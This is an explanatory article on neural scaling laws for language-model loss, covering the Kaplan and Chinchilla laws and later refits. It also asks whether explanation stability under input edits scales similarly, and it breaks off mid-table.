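# Scaling laws for language-model loss and their extension to explanation stability and other properties

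## What scaling laws and explanation stability are

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a neural network's performance to its size, the amount of data it learned from, or the computing power used to train it. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, traces the idea back at least to a 2001 study of how software got better at choosing between easily confused words as it saw more text. The best-known laws come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which found that a language model's prediction error falls along smooth curves as model size, training data and computing power each increase. Developers use such curves to decide how large a model to build, and how much text to train it on, before they pay for the full training run.

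Those laws describe how well a model predicts text. Researchers have since asked whether other properties change as regularly with size. One is explanation stability, which is whether the stated reason for a model's decision stays the same when somebody corrects a typo in the input. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study from the business-software company Workday, found that explanations changed less often in larger models. It says this parallels the laws of Kaplan and colleagues, "extending them to the explanation domain". Whether the finding does extend them depends on what counts as a law and on how useful a stable explanation is.

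### Tokens, parameters, compute and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the data of Kaplan and colleagues, 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary (50,257 in their case) a probability of coming next. Its parameters are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and training repeatedly adjusts them so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

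Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens needs around 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

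Loss is a language model's average penalty per token. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the natural logarithm makes the unit a nat. Suppose a model reads "The film was good" and gives probability 0.1 to "film", 0.5 to "was" and 0.2 to "good". The penalties are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, so the loss is 1.54 nats per token. Doubling all three probabilities would lower the loss by 0.69. The loss is 0 when the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, and 10.8 when it gives equal probability to each of 50,257 possible tokens.

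### Power laws and the floor beneath them

A power law is a relation of the form y = a·x^(−b). Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a − b·log x, so a power law plotted on two logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope −b. The exponent b sets how fast y falls as x grows. Every tenfold increase in x multiplies y by the same factor, 10^(−b). With b = 0.1, that factor is about 0.79, and x must increase about a thousandfold to halve y.

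Loss cannot follow such a line forever. If a sentence is equally likely to continue with "good" or "bad", the best a model can do is give each word a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats. Averaged over all text, this unavoidable uncertainty is the entropy of the data. The formula therefore usually includes a constant, L = E + a·x^(−b), where E is the irreducible loss that the curve approaches at infinite scale. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets E as an estimate of that entropy and the remainder as the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) splits the loss the same way, with a gap that shrinks to zero if training succeeds. Kaplan and colleagues used formulas without this constant, though they noted that performance "must flatten out eventually before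 reaching zero loss".

The floor straightens the picture only after subtraction: it is L − E, not L, that gives a line on logarithmic axes. And nobody observes E directly. It comes out of the same fit as the exponent, which is why Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, warns that an error in the floor can distort the exponent. Here are two invented loss curves that agree on the two smallest models:

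| Model size, relative to the smallest | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor, exponent about 0.06 | 4.00 | 3.49 | 3.04 | 2.65 | 1.75 |
| Floor of 1.5, exponent 0.10 | 4.00 | 3.49 | 3.08 | 2.75 | 2.13 |

At a hundred times the starting size, the curves differ by about one per cent, a difference that noise could easily hide, but at a million times their predictions are quite different.

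### Trend, fitted law, predictive law

The word "law" covers claims of very different strength in this literature, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

A scale trend is the weakest kind of finding, in which some measure moves in one direction as models grow but nobody has tested a formula. A handful of model sizes can establish a trend if the models differ in little besides size. The best way to ensure this is a training sweep, in which researchers train a set of models by one recipe and vary only size, data or compute. Comparing released models is cheaper, but models from different makers or generations also differ in training data, method and architecture, and any of these could produce the trend.

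A fitted scaling law adds a specific formula, and testing it requires enough models, spread widely enough in size, that the formula could have failed to fit. A power law with a floor has three adjustable numbers and will pass exactly through almost any three steadily falling points, so three models cannot test it. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers, 45 of which quantified a scaling law. Of those 45, the papers that reported the number of data points per fit used from 4 to several hundred, mostly fewer than 50.

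A predictive scaling law has also correctly forecast the loss of models larger than any used in the fit. This property makes the curves useful for planning, but most of the surveyed papers reported no meaningful validation. A close fit does not show that a curve will forecast well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, built a synthetic data set on which two curves both came within 1% of the best possible fit. When they extended the curves to 300 times the training range, the two estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four real sets of training runs, the estimates differed by factors of 14 to 146 among curves that fit the data at least as well as the one found by the standard procedure. Some of that spread arose because the standard procedure stopped short of the best fit, but the synthetic case shows that better optimisation would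 not remove the problem.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tests each fitted curve it plots on points left out of the fit and shows how far the curve misses them. A curve that passes this test still holds only within its own experimental family, where the architecture, data mixture and evaluation are comparable. Zhao therefore says that the word "law" should be read with care.

### Explaining a decision by deleting words

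Feature attribution is the kind of explanation at issue in the Workday study. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, define it as a method that gives each part of the input a score for its importance to the model's prediction. What "importance" means depends on the method. Some methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input; these require access to the model's internals. Leave-one-out scoring needs only the model's answers. It deletes one word at a time and records how far the probability of the original answer falls:

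score of a word = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text without that word)

Take the review "A slow but moving film", and suppose a classifier calls it positive with probability 0.90. The numbers below are invented.

| Word deleted | Probability of "positive" afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| slow | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| but | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| moving | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| film | 0.88 | 0.02 |

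The explanation is the ranking, with "moving" at the top. "Slow" has a negative score because the review looks more favourable without it. A text of n words takes n + 1 queries, one for the full text and one for each deletion.

Suppose "film" is then misspelled as "flim" and the procedure is run again. The explanation is stable under this edit if "moving" still comes first, rather than another word such as "but". The flip rate is the share of trials in which the top word changes, and it is the main measure that Zhang and colleagues used. Their edits included swapping and deleting letters, removing or reordering words, substituting synonyms, and machine-translating the text into German and back.

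### Stable, faithful, plausible

Explanation stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input is slightly edited. An early formal version comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. Write f(x) for the list of scores that explains the model's output on input x. The explanation is locally Lipschitz if, around every input x₀, there is some distance δ and some constant L such that

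‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x₀‖ whenever ‖x − x₀‖ < δ.

Near x₀, the explanation changes by at most L times as much as the input does, so a small L means a stable explanation. To estimate L, one searches near an input for the point with the largest ratio of explanation change to input change. L has no ideal value, and the two researchers used it only to compare methods. They found large changes in explanations where the model's output had hardly changed. In one image example, the classifier gave the same label with probabilities 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the two explanations were strikingly different.

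This definition fits text badly because a word like "moving" can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. For discrete inputs, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a weaker version that finds the largest ratio among the examples in a data set. The flip rate is even further from the original definition because it ignores how much the scores change and counts only whether the top-ranked word changes. It also averages over sampled edits, while the Lipschitz constant measures the worst case, so a model with a low flip rate may still have some small edit that completely changes its explanation.

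Stability does not measure whether an explanation is true. Discussing that requires two more terms, faithfulness and plausibility, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard account of both. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation.

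In the film review example, an explanation can be stable and plausible but wrong about the classifier. An explainer could ignore the classifier and simply mark the word that ranks highest in a dictionary of praise. It would mark "moving" in the original review, after the typo, and after the "A" is deleted, and readers would find that plausible. The classifier, however, might have learned from reviews in which "but" appeared mostly in favourable verdicts, so that deleting "but" cuts the probability from 0.90 to 0.40, while deleting "moving" cuts it only to 0.85. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own measure, writing that a model can be "stable yet stably misleading".

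Leave-one-out scores are computed from the model's outputs, but they can still mislead. In "A slow but moving, tender film", deleting either word of praise leaves the other to support the positive decision, so both may get low scores and "but" may rank first across repeated edits, although deleting both words of praise would reverse the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg list the independence of words from one another among the assumptions behind such explanations, but decline to endorse it. A common check on faithfulness is erasure, which means deleting the words an explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the decision changes. For leave-one-out scores, this check is circular if it removes only one word, because the score was computed from that same deletion, but it becomes informative if it removes several words at once.

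Instability, however, is evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much work on faithfulness assumes a model reasons similarly when it gives similar answers to similar inputs. On that assumption, an explanation that changes between two such inputs must be wrong about at least one of them. This test is much better at disproving faithfulness than proving it, because proof would require checking nearly every possible input. It also depends on the assumption being true. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model itself is not, since an unstable explanation may be the accurate one for someone debugging an unstable model. Their companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), treats faithfulness and stability as separate requirements, each with its own test.

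### What else "stability" can mean

The work described so far edits the text and keeps one model fixed, but explanations can also change when the model is retrained and the text stays the same. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compares classifiers that share architecture, data and training schedule and differ only in their random starting parameters. Even where two of them made identical predictions, they could rank the words differently. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) describes a larger version with 200 fine-tuned copies of a model that differ only in the random seed, and compares explanations only among copies of equivalent accuracy and on texts that all of them label alike. A model's explanations could be stable under one kind of change and unstable under the other. For example, each copy might rank the same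 word highest however many typos are added, while different copies rank different words highest. The Workday measurements concern edits to the input, so they don't show whether explanations are stable under retraining.

Jin and colleagues use "stability" in another sense. They call an explanation stable if the prediction stays the same when a few more features are added to those the explanation selected. Because this tests the prediction rather than the explanation, their results do not bear directly on flip rates.

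Loss measures capability, since it records how well the model does the task it was trained for. Explanation stability also depends partly on capability, which complicates the idea of extending scaling laws "beyond capability". A model that recognises "flim" as a misspelt "film" will tend to keep both its verdict and its word scores the same, and recognising misspellings is a skill. *Safetywashing* (2024) found a similar problem with safety benchmarks. It measured how closely each benchmark tracked training compute and a general capability score across common chat models, and found that many benchmarks improve simply because models become more capable. A property can therefore improve with size without having any scaling behaviour of its own. To show that explanation stability has its own scaling behaviour, a study would have to separate the effect of size from the effect of doing the task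 better.

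## How language-model loss falls with size, data and compute in Kaplan et al.

Kaplan and colleagues based their laws on training runs that varied in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the length of training. Nearly all the models were Transformers, the neural-network design that most language models still use. A Transformer passes tokens through a stack of layers, each of which combines information from different tokens (the attention step) and then transforms each token separately (the feed-forward step). The team used the decoder-only version, in which a token receives information only from the tokens before it, so the network can't use the token it is supposed to predict. Each model processed 1,024 tokens at a time.

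### The text, the models and what counts as size

The text came from WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million documents taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Each link had earned at least three points of "karma", Reddit's tally of votes, which the team took as a rough sign that people found the page interesting. The team set aside 660 million of the collection's 22.9 billion tokens for testing, so the reported losses are for text the models had not trained on.

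The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the training sets held between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. A standard run made 250,000 parameter updates, each on a batch of about half a million tokens. That comes to 131 billion tokens, or roughly six passes through the largest training set.

These parameter counts leave out the embeddings. Before its first layer, a Transformer looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one list of numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. A second table does the same for positions in the text. Kaplan and colleagues excluded both tables, which leaves approximately

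N ≈ 12 × (number of layers) × (width)²,

where the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the network. For a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, N is 1.47 billion, and the two tables would add only 82 million. For a model with 2 layers and a width of 128, N is about 393,000, while the tables hold 6.6 million parameters, 17 times as many.

When Kaplan et al. plotted loss against total parameter count, models with different numbers of layers fell on different curves. When they excluded embedding parameters, the curves merged into one. But the exclusion reduces the parameter count of small models by a much larger fraction than that of large ones, so it also changes the slope of any line fitted through both.

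### Three laws, each with its own bottleneck

The paper gives one power law each for model size, data and compute. Compute is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| Bottleneck | Loss | Effect of doubling the resource | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | × 0.95 | about 9,000 times |
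| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | × 0.94 | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, C | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | × 0.97 | about 1,000,000 times |

The last two columns follow from the exponents. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. Halving the loss by adding parameters alone requires 2^(1/0.076), or about 9,000, times as many. By this law, a model with 1 million parameters reaches a loss of 4.0 nats per token, and one with 1.5 billion reaches 2.3. The constant 8.8 × 10¹³ is the number of parameters at which the formula gives a loss of 1 nat per token. Like the other large constants, it has no deeper meaning, and it would change with a different vocabulary.

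Each law holds only while the other resources are plentiful. The parameter law describes models trained almost to convergence, the point where further training hardly helps, on enough text to avoid overfitting. A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to new text. For the data law, Kaplan et al. trained one large model, with 36 layers and a width of 1,280, on smaller and smaller portions of WebText2 and stopped each run once the test loss no longer fell. The compute law assumes ample data and the best model size for each budget.

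The compute law also assumes training with small batches, which use compute efficiently but require many sequential updates. Large batches require fewer updates but waste some compute. At an intermediate size, called the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues trained most models with the same batch size, then estimated how much compute each run would have needed with much smaller batches. The exponent was 0.057 for the compute actually used and 0.050 for the estimated compute. They recommended the law based on estimated compute for predictions, and its exponent is the well-known one.

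The evidence for the three fitted scaling laws is uneven. The parameter law spans six orders of magnitude and the compute law eight, but the data law spans only a little more than two. Kaplan et al. tried other formulas, including logarithms, and judged by eye that power laws fitted much better. They left one-layer models out of the parameter and compute fits because the step from one layer to two made a visible lump in the compute data. They also left the largest models, which had not finished converging, out of the parameter fit. Including these models changed the fitted values only marginally.

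### Size and data together

Real training runs are short of both parameters and text to some degree. For that case the paper combines two of the laws:

L(N, D) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D ]^α_D

The fitted values are α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. They differ slightly from those above because the team fitted all four at once. The equation reduces to a power law in parameters alone when data is unlimited, and to one in data alone when parameters are unlimited. Its form also assumes that overfitting shrinks in proportion to 1/D when D is large, as the noise in a sample does. The team acknowledged that this assumption was a guess with weak theoretical support, and relied mainly on the quality of the fit to justify it. The fit was good except for the smallest data set, of about 20 million tokens, where one pass through the data took only 40 updates.

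The formula gives these losses for four combinations within the range of the experiments:

| | 2.2 billion tokens | 22 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| 1 billion parameters | 2.62 | 2.37 |

Training the small model on ten times as much data lowers its loss by 0.09, and giving it ten times as many parameters lowers it by 0.24. Doing both lowers it by about 0.5, more than the sum of the two. A shortage of either data or parameters limits the benefit of adding more of the other.

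Later data support this interaction. Across a published grid of 404 training runs, *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) estimated that increasing parameters and data together lowered the loss by more than their separate effects would suggest. The widely used Chinchilla law of 2022 cannot represent this because it simply adds a size term to a data term. *Skaling* restores the outer exponent from Kaplan et al.'s 2020 formula but gives size and data independent exponents inside the brackets.

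In the joint formula, the extra loss from overfitting depends on N^0.74/D, so a model eight times as large needs about five times the data to keep that extra loss constant. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model needs at least roughly 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens to keep it within 0.02 nats, the variation in loss between runs with different random seeds. For a billion parameters that is 23 billion tokens, almost exactly the size of WebText2, so their largest models had slightly too little data.

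### Training time

A fourth law describes how the loss falls during training when text is unlimited:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

S is the number of updates, adjusted to what the run would have needed with very large batches. The first term is the loss a model of size N would eventually reach, and the second is the excess loss from stopping training early. For a model with a billion parameters, the first term is 2.35, and the excess is 0.31 after 10,000 adjusted updates and 0.05 after 100,000.

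The constants in the second term are the same for models of every size, so one can roughly estimate the final loss of a longer run from the early part of training, after the first unstable phase. The fit is poor near the start of training and best near the end.

### How to spend a fixed budget

Compute (C) is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and longer training. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would be about five times as large and train on about twice as much text. Most of the extra tokens would go into larger batches, because the best number of updates barely grew, as C^0.03.

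The fitted constants turn this rule into actual sizes:

| Compute, in petaflop/s-days | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 15 |
| 1,000 | 200 billion | 130 billion | 0.6 |

This looks odd next to the single-variable laws, where data has the larger exponent and so lowers the loss faster. The explanation in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), that extra data also takes compute, is true but insufficient, because doubling the parameters takes as much compute as doubling the tokens. Zhao derives the best allocation for a loss made up of a size term and a data term. With exponents of 0.076 for size and 0.095 for data, the formula gives a much more even split, with parameters growing only as C^0.56.

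The preference for large models comes from the law for training time. Using 1% more compute for parameters reduces the first term of that law by about 0.077%, while using it for updates reduces the second term by 0.76%. The two options are equally good when the second term is about a tenth of the first, so training should stop when the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach. To keep that proportion, a model ten times as large needs only about 26% more updates. Most additional compute can therefore go into parameters, with a share for larger batches. The predicted exponent for model size is 0.71, close to the 0.73 the team found in their runs.

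Kaplan et al. assumed that researchers typically trained a model until its loss was within about 2% of the value it would eventually reach. They estimated that a model 2.7 times as large, stopped while its loss was still 10% above its eventual value, would reach the same loss with 65% less compute. Any model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size would need at most 20% more compute.

The rule favoured very large models trained on comparatively little text, and developers built such models. Van Duijn and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The Chinchilla study later found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

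### What mattered less than size

At a fixed size, a network's shape had little effect on its loss. Varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly, and a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size. Only networks with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions clearly departed from the trend of loss with size.

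The details of a particular Transformer hardly affected the loss, but the type of network mattered more. Kaplan et al. also trained LSTMs, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as Transformers of the same size did, but they did worse on later tokens, where a model has more preceding text to use. The constants in the laws are therefore specific to Transformers.

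Kaplan et al. also took models trained on WebText2 and tested them on books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web. Loss on these texts was higher than on WebText2 by a roughly constant amount, and it fell with model size at almost the same rate. A model's loss on the other texts depended almost entirely on its WebText2 loss, regardless of whether it had reached that loss early or late in training.

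Larger models also needed fewer updates and less text than smaller models to reach a given loss. The difference was almost a hundredfold between the smallest model that could reach the loss and a very large one. This is another reason the allocation rule requires so little data.

### Earlier work and other kinds of data

Before Kaplan et al., researchers already knew that error could fall as a power law in the amount of training data. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu divided training sets into portions of increasing size and searched for the best model for each. They found power laws in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The exponents for language models were small, about 0.066 for word-level models and 0.094 for character-level models. Changing the architecture shifted the curve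 up or down but left the exponent almost unchanged.

In their image results, the same kind of classifier, trained on the same pictures, had an exponent of 0.31 when only the first guess counted and 0.49 when any of five guesses could be right. Anyone extending scaling laws to new properties should therefore expect the exponent to depend on how they score the model as well as on the model itself.

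The two studies also disagree about how model size and data should grow together. Hestness and colleagues found that the best model size for word prediction grew as about D^0.69, where D is the size of the data set, so data had to grow faster than the model. Kaplan and colleagues, who noted the conflict, found that data could grow more slowly than the model. The questions differed slightly, since Hestness's team looked for the best model for a given data set and Kaplan's team looked for enough data to avoid overfitting. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) fitted a joint formula for size and data similar to the one in Kaplan et al. (2020).

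Later in 2020, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, by Tom Henighan, Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI, extended the analysis to images, video, pairs of images and captions, and mathematics problems. In each domain the loss followed a power law, usually with a floor. The exponents varied a good deal. For model size, the exponent was 0.24 on images of 8 × 8 pixels and 0.13 on images of 32 × 32. The best model size grew with compute, C, at a much more consistent rate, roughly C^0.7 in every domain.

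The floors are harder to interpret. For small images, the fits against model size and against compute gave almost the same floor, as they should if the floor measures how unpredictable the data is. The team could not estimate a floor for language. The mathematics problems each have one correct answer, so their floor should be zero, but the two fits gave 0.28 and 0.14. A fitted floor may therefore include limits of the model or the training method as well as unpredictability in the data.

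In the mathematics experiments, larger models did better on problems harder than any in their training data. But when Henighan and his co-workers compared models of different sizes with the same training loss, the models did about equally well on these problems, so size helped only by lowering the loss. Researchers could use the same comparison to test whether size affects explanation stability apart from its effect on loss.

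### Where the laws must fail

A power law without a floor has to fail eventually, and Kaplan and colleagues calculated roughly where theirs would. Their allocation rule increases data very slowly. The data law, however, sets a lower limit on the loss that a model can reach with a given amount of text. If one follows the allocation rule far enough, the compute law promises a loss below that limit. Using the paper's constants:

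| Compute, in petaflop/s-days | Loss according to the compute law | Lowest loss the data law allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 1.49 |

The two laws cannot both be right at a million petaflop/s-days. Kaplan et al. estimate that they cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 1.7 nats per token, but warn that these values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They conjectured that 1.7 nats might be close to the entropy of language, the loss at which a model has learned everything reliable in the text. The calculation doesn't require this interpretation, because two straight lines with different slopes always cross somewhere. The crossing may show only that one of the fits was wrong.

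*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* found the same conflict in image models and offers a less dramatic explanation. Small models learn inefficiently from a single pass through their data, and larger models learn more efficiently. Part of the steep fall in the compute law may come from this improvement, which must end once a model learns nearly as much from one pass as it would from repeated passes. The compute curve would then bend to follow the data curve. The paper adds that the best balance between model size and data might change at that point.

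In 2020, Kaplan et al. wrote that they lacked "a solid theoretical understanding for any of our proposed scaling laws", and that this made it hard to say when to trust the laws. They compared the laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without following its molecules, and hoped that somebody would find the underlying mechanics. Several explanations of the exponents have appeared since. The practical gaps they listed include little work on very small data sets and no attempt to adjust the safeguards against overfitting as model size and data changed.

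Kaplan et al. claimed only to have measured loss, and their paper contains no measurements of explanations. They expected larger models to perform better, but left it to later research to test whether lower loss would improve results on useful language tasks. They also warned that a smooth loss curve could hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

The compute law had its first large test within months, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, extended the curve by two more orders of magnitude of compute and found only small deviations from the prediction. A year later, *Scaling Language Models* (2021) fitted power laws to models of 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters and found that the 280-billion-parameter Gopher clearly departed from them on many data sets. The paper suggests that either Gopher had not trained for long enough or the power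 law no longer held at that size.

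## How later training runs and refits changed the loss law

The biggest revision of the 2020 laws came from DeepMind. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. Researchers usually call this the Chinchilla study, after the model the team trained to test the result.

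### Three estimates of the best balance

The team estimated the balance in three ways. In the first, they trained models of each size for four different lengths of time, the longest 16 times the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they noted the size of the model with the lowest loss. They fitted a power law relating those sizes to compute and got an exponent of 0.50.

The second method is the equal-compute sweep, or IsoFLOP sweep (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). The team fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes at each budget, using less text for the larger ones. At each budget, the losses form a valley when plotted against model size, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest are trained on too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best model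 size for that budget. They then fitted a power law through the nine lowest points, which gave an exponent of 0.49.

For the third method, they fitted one formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, A/N^α is the loss due to limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to limited training. Compute C is about 6ND, so at a fixed budget a model with 1% more parameters must train on 1% fewer tokens. This lowers the size term by α% and raises the data term by β%. At the best allocation the two changes cancel, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The exponent is close to one half when α and β are similar, and the team's fit gave 0.46.

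| Method | Exponent for parameters | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss along training curves | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 |
| Equal-compute sweeps | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 |
| Kaplan et al. | 0.73 | |

The difference between 0.73 and 0.50 compounds as budgets grow:

| | 10 times the compute | 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan et al.: parameters | × 5.4 | × 155 |
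| Kaplan et al.: tokens | × 1.9 | × 6.5 |
| Chinchilla: parameters | × 3.2 | × 32 |
| Chinchilla: tokens | × 3.2 | × 32 |

For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, the three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion. The team therefore trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of texts, and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The forecast had extrapolated to almost 200 times the compute of the largest equal-compute sweep. The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), and its larger training set was more likely to contain some of the test text. Hoffmann and colleagues also note that they had only two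 comparable runs at that scale. At their highest budgets, the best size grew a little more slowly than a power law, so even their rule may recommend models that are too large.

Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher, but this made almost no difference to the toxicity of its unprompted text. When its developers generated 25,000 passages without a prompt, the mean toxicity score was 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher.

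### Why Kaplan et al. got a higher exponent

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between the exponents to the learning-rate schedule, but two later studies found that the schedule explains little of it. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and it normally climbs during a short warm-up and then declines. Kaplan et al. planned the decline for runs of 131 billion tokens, so a loss read off early in a run came from a model whose learning rate was still high. A shorter run with its own schedule would have reached a lower loss.

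Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to the parameter count. Kaplan et al. had left out the embedding tables. If a Transformer's proportions stay fixed, its other parameters grow as the cube of its width, while the embeddings grow only in proportion to the width. From the Chinchilla models, the two researchers estimated that

total parameters ≈ N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

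where N excludes embeddings. At a billion parameters the embeddings add less than 5%, but at 10 million they double the count.

Pearce and Song put this relation into the Chinchilla formula and found that the best N no longer follows a power law of compute. Its slope on logarithmic axes is about 0.76 for very small models, rises briefly, and settles at 0.51 for very large ones. When they simulated 20 models across the size range of Kaplan et al. and fitted a straight line, they got a slope of 0.78 with one set of Chinchilla constants and 0.74 with another. They then trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and analysed the same runs twice. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings.

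The same analysis accounts for the law Kaplan et al. found relating loss to compute. In the Chinchilla law, the loss above its floor falls with compute with an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178, depending on the constants. When data simulated from that law were limited to small models and fitted without embedding parameters or a floor, the exponent was 0.066 to 0.069, not far from the 0.057 that Kaplan et al. measured.

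Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, investigated the question with more than 900 training runs. They copied the 2020 set-up on two collections of web text, then corrected one feature after another. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan et al. had found before adjusting for batch size.

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
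|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 set-up | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Final layer's computation counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warm-up shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decline matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, constant learning rate | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The first correction overlaps with Pearce and Song's. Looking up a token in a table takes almost no compute, but a Transformer ends with a large multiplication that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Kaplan et al. reused the embedding table for this step and left the step out of their compute figures, which understated compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

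The warm-up lasted 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens, at every model size. Small models would ideally have finished training before it ended, so they had to train for longer than was efficient. This made the best model size at low compute budgets look smaller than it was, which steepened the line. The batch size of half a million tokens had a similar effect because it left small models with only a few hundred updates. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, although the Chinchilla team had thought this fix essential.

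Two of these errors happened to nearly cancel in the law for loss. Poor training settings made small models look worse than they were, and leaving the final layer out of the compute count made them seem to need less compute. Porian and colleagues found that their first and last curves of loss against compute almost overlapped, although the two set-ups implied very different model sizes. Kaplan et al. could therefore predict the loss fairly well and still recommend the wrong model size.

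Porian and colleagues worked at roughly the scale of the 2020 study, well below that of the Chinchilla runs. They tuned their settings for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which might have biased their results towards that ratio, but they checked for this and judged the effect small.

### A mistake in the third Chinchilla estimate

The narrowest interval in the Chinchilla study, 0.454 to 0.455, was the least reliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). DeepMind had not released the data, so they reconstructed it from a published scatter plot, reading size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. They recovered 245 runs and excluded five that had very little text per parameter and oddly high losses.

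| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
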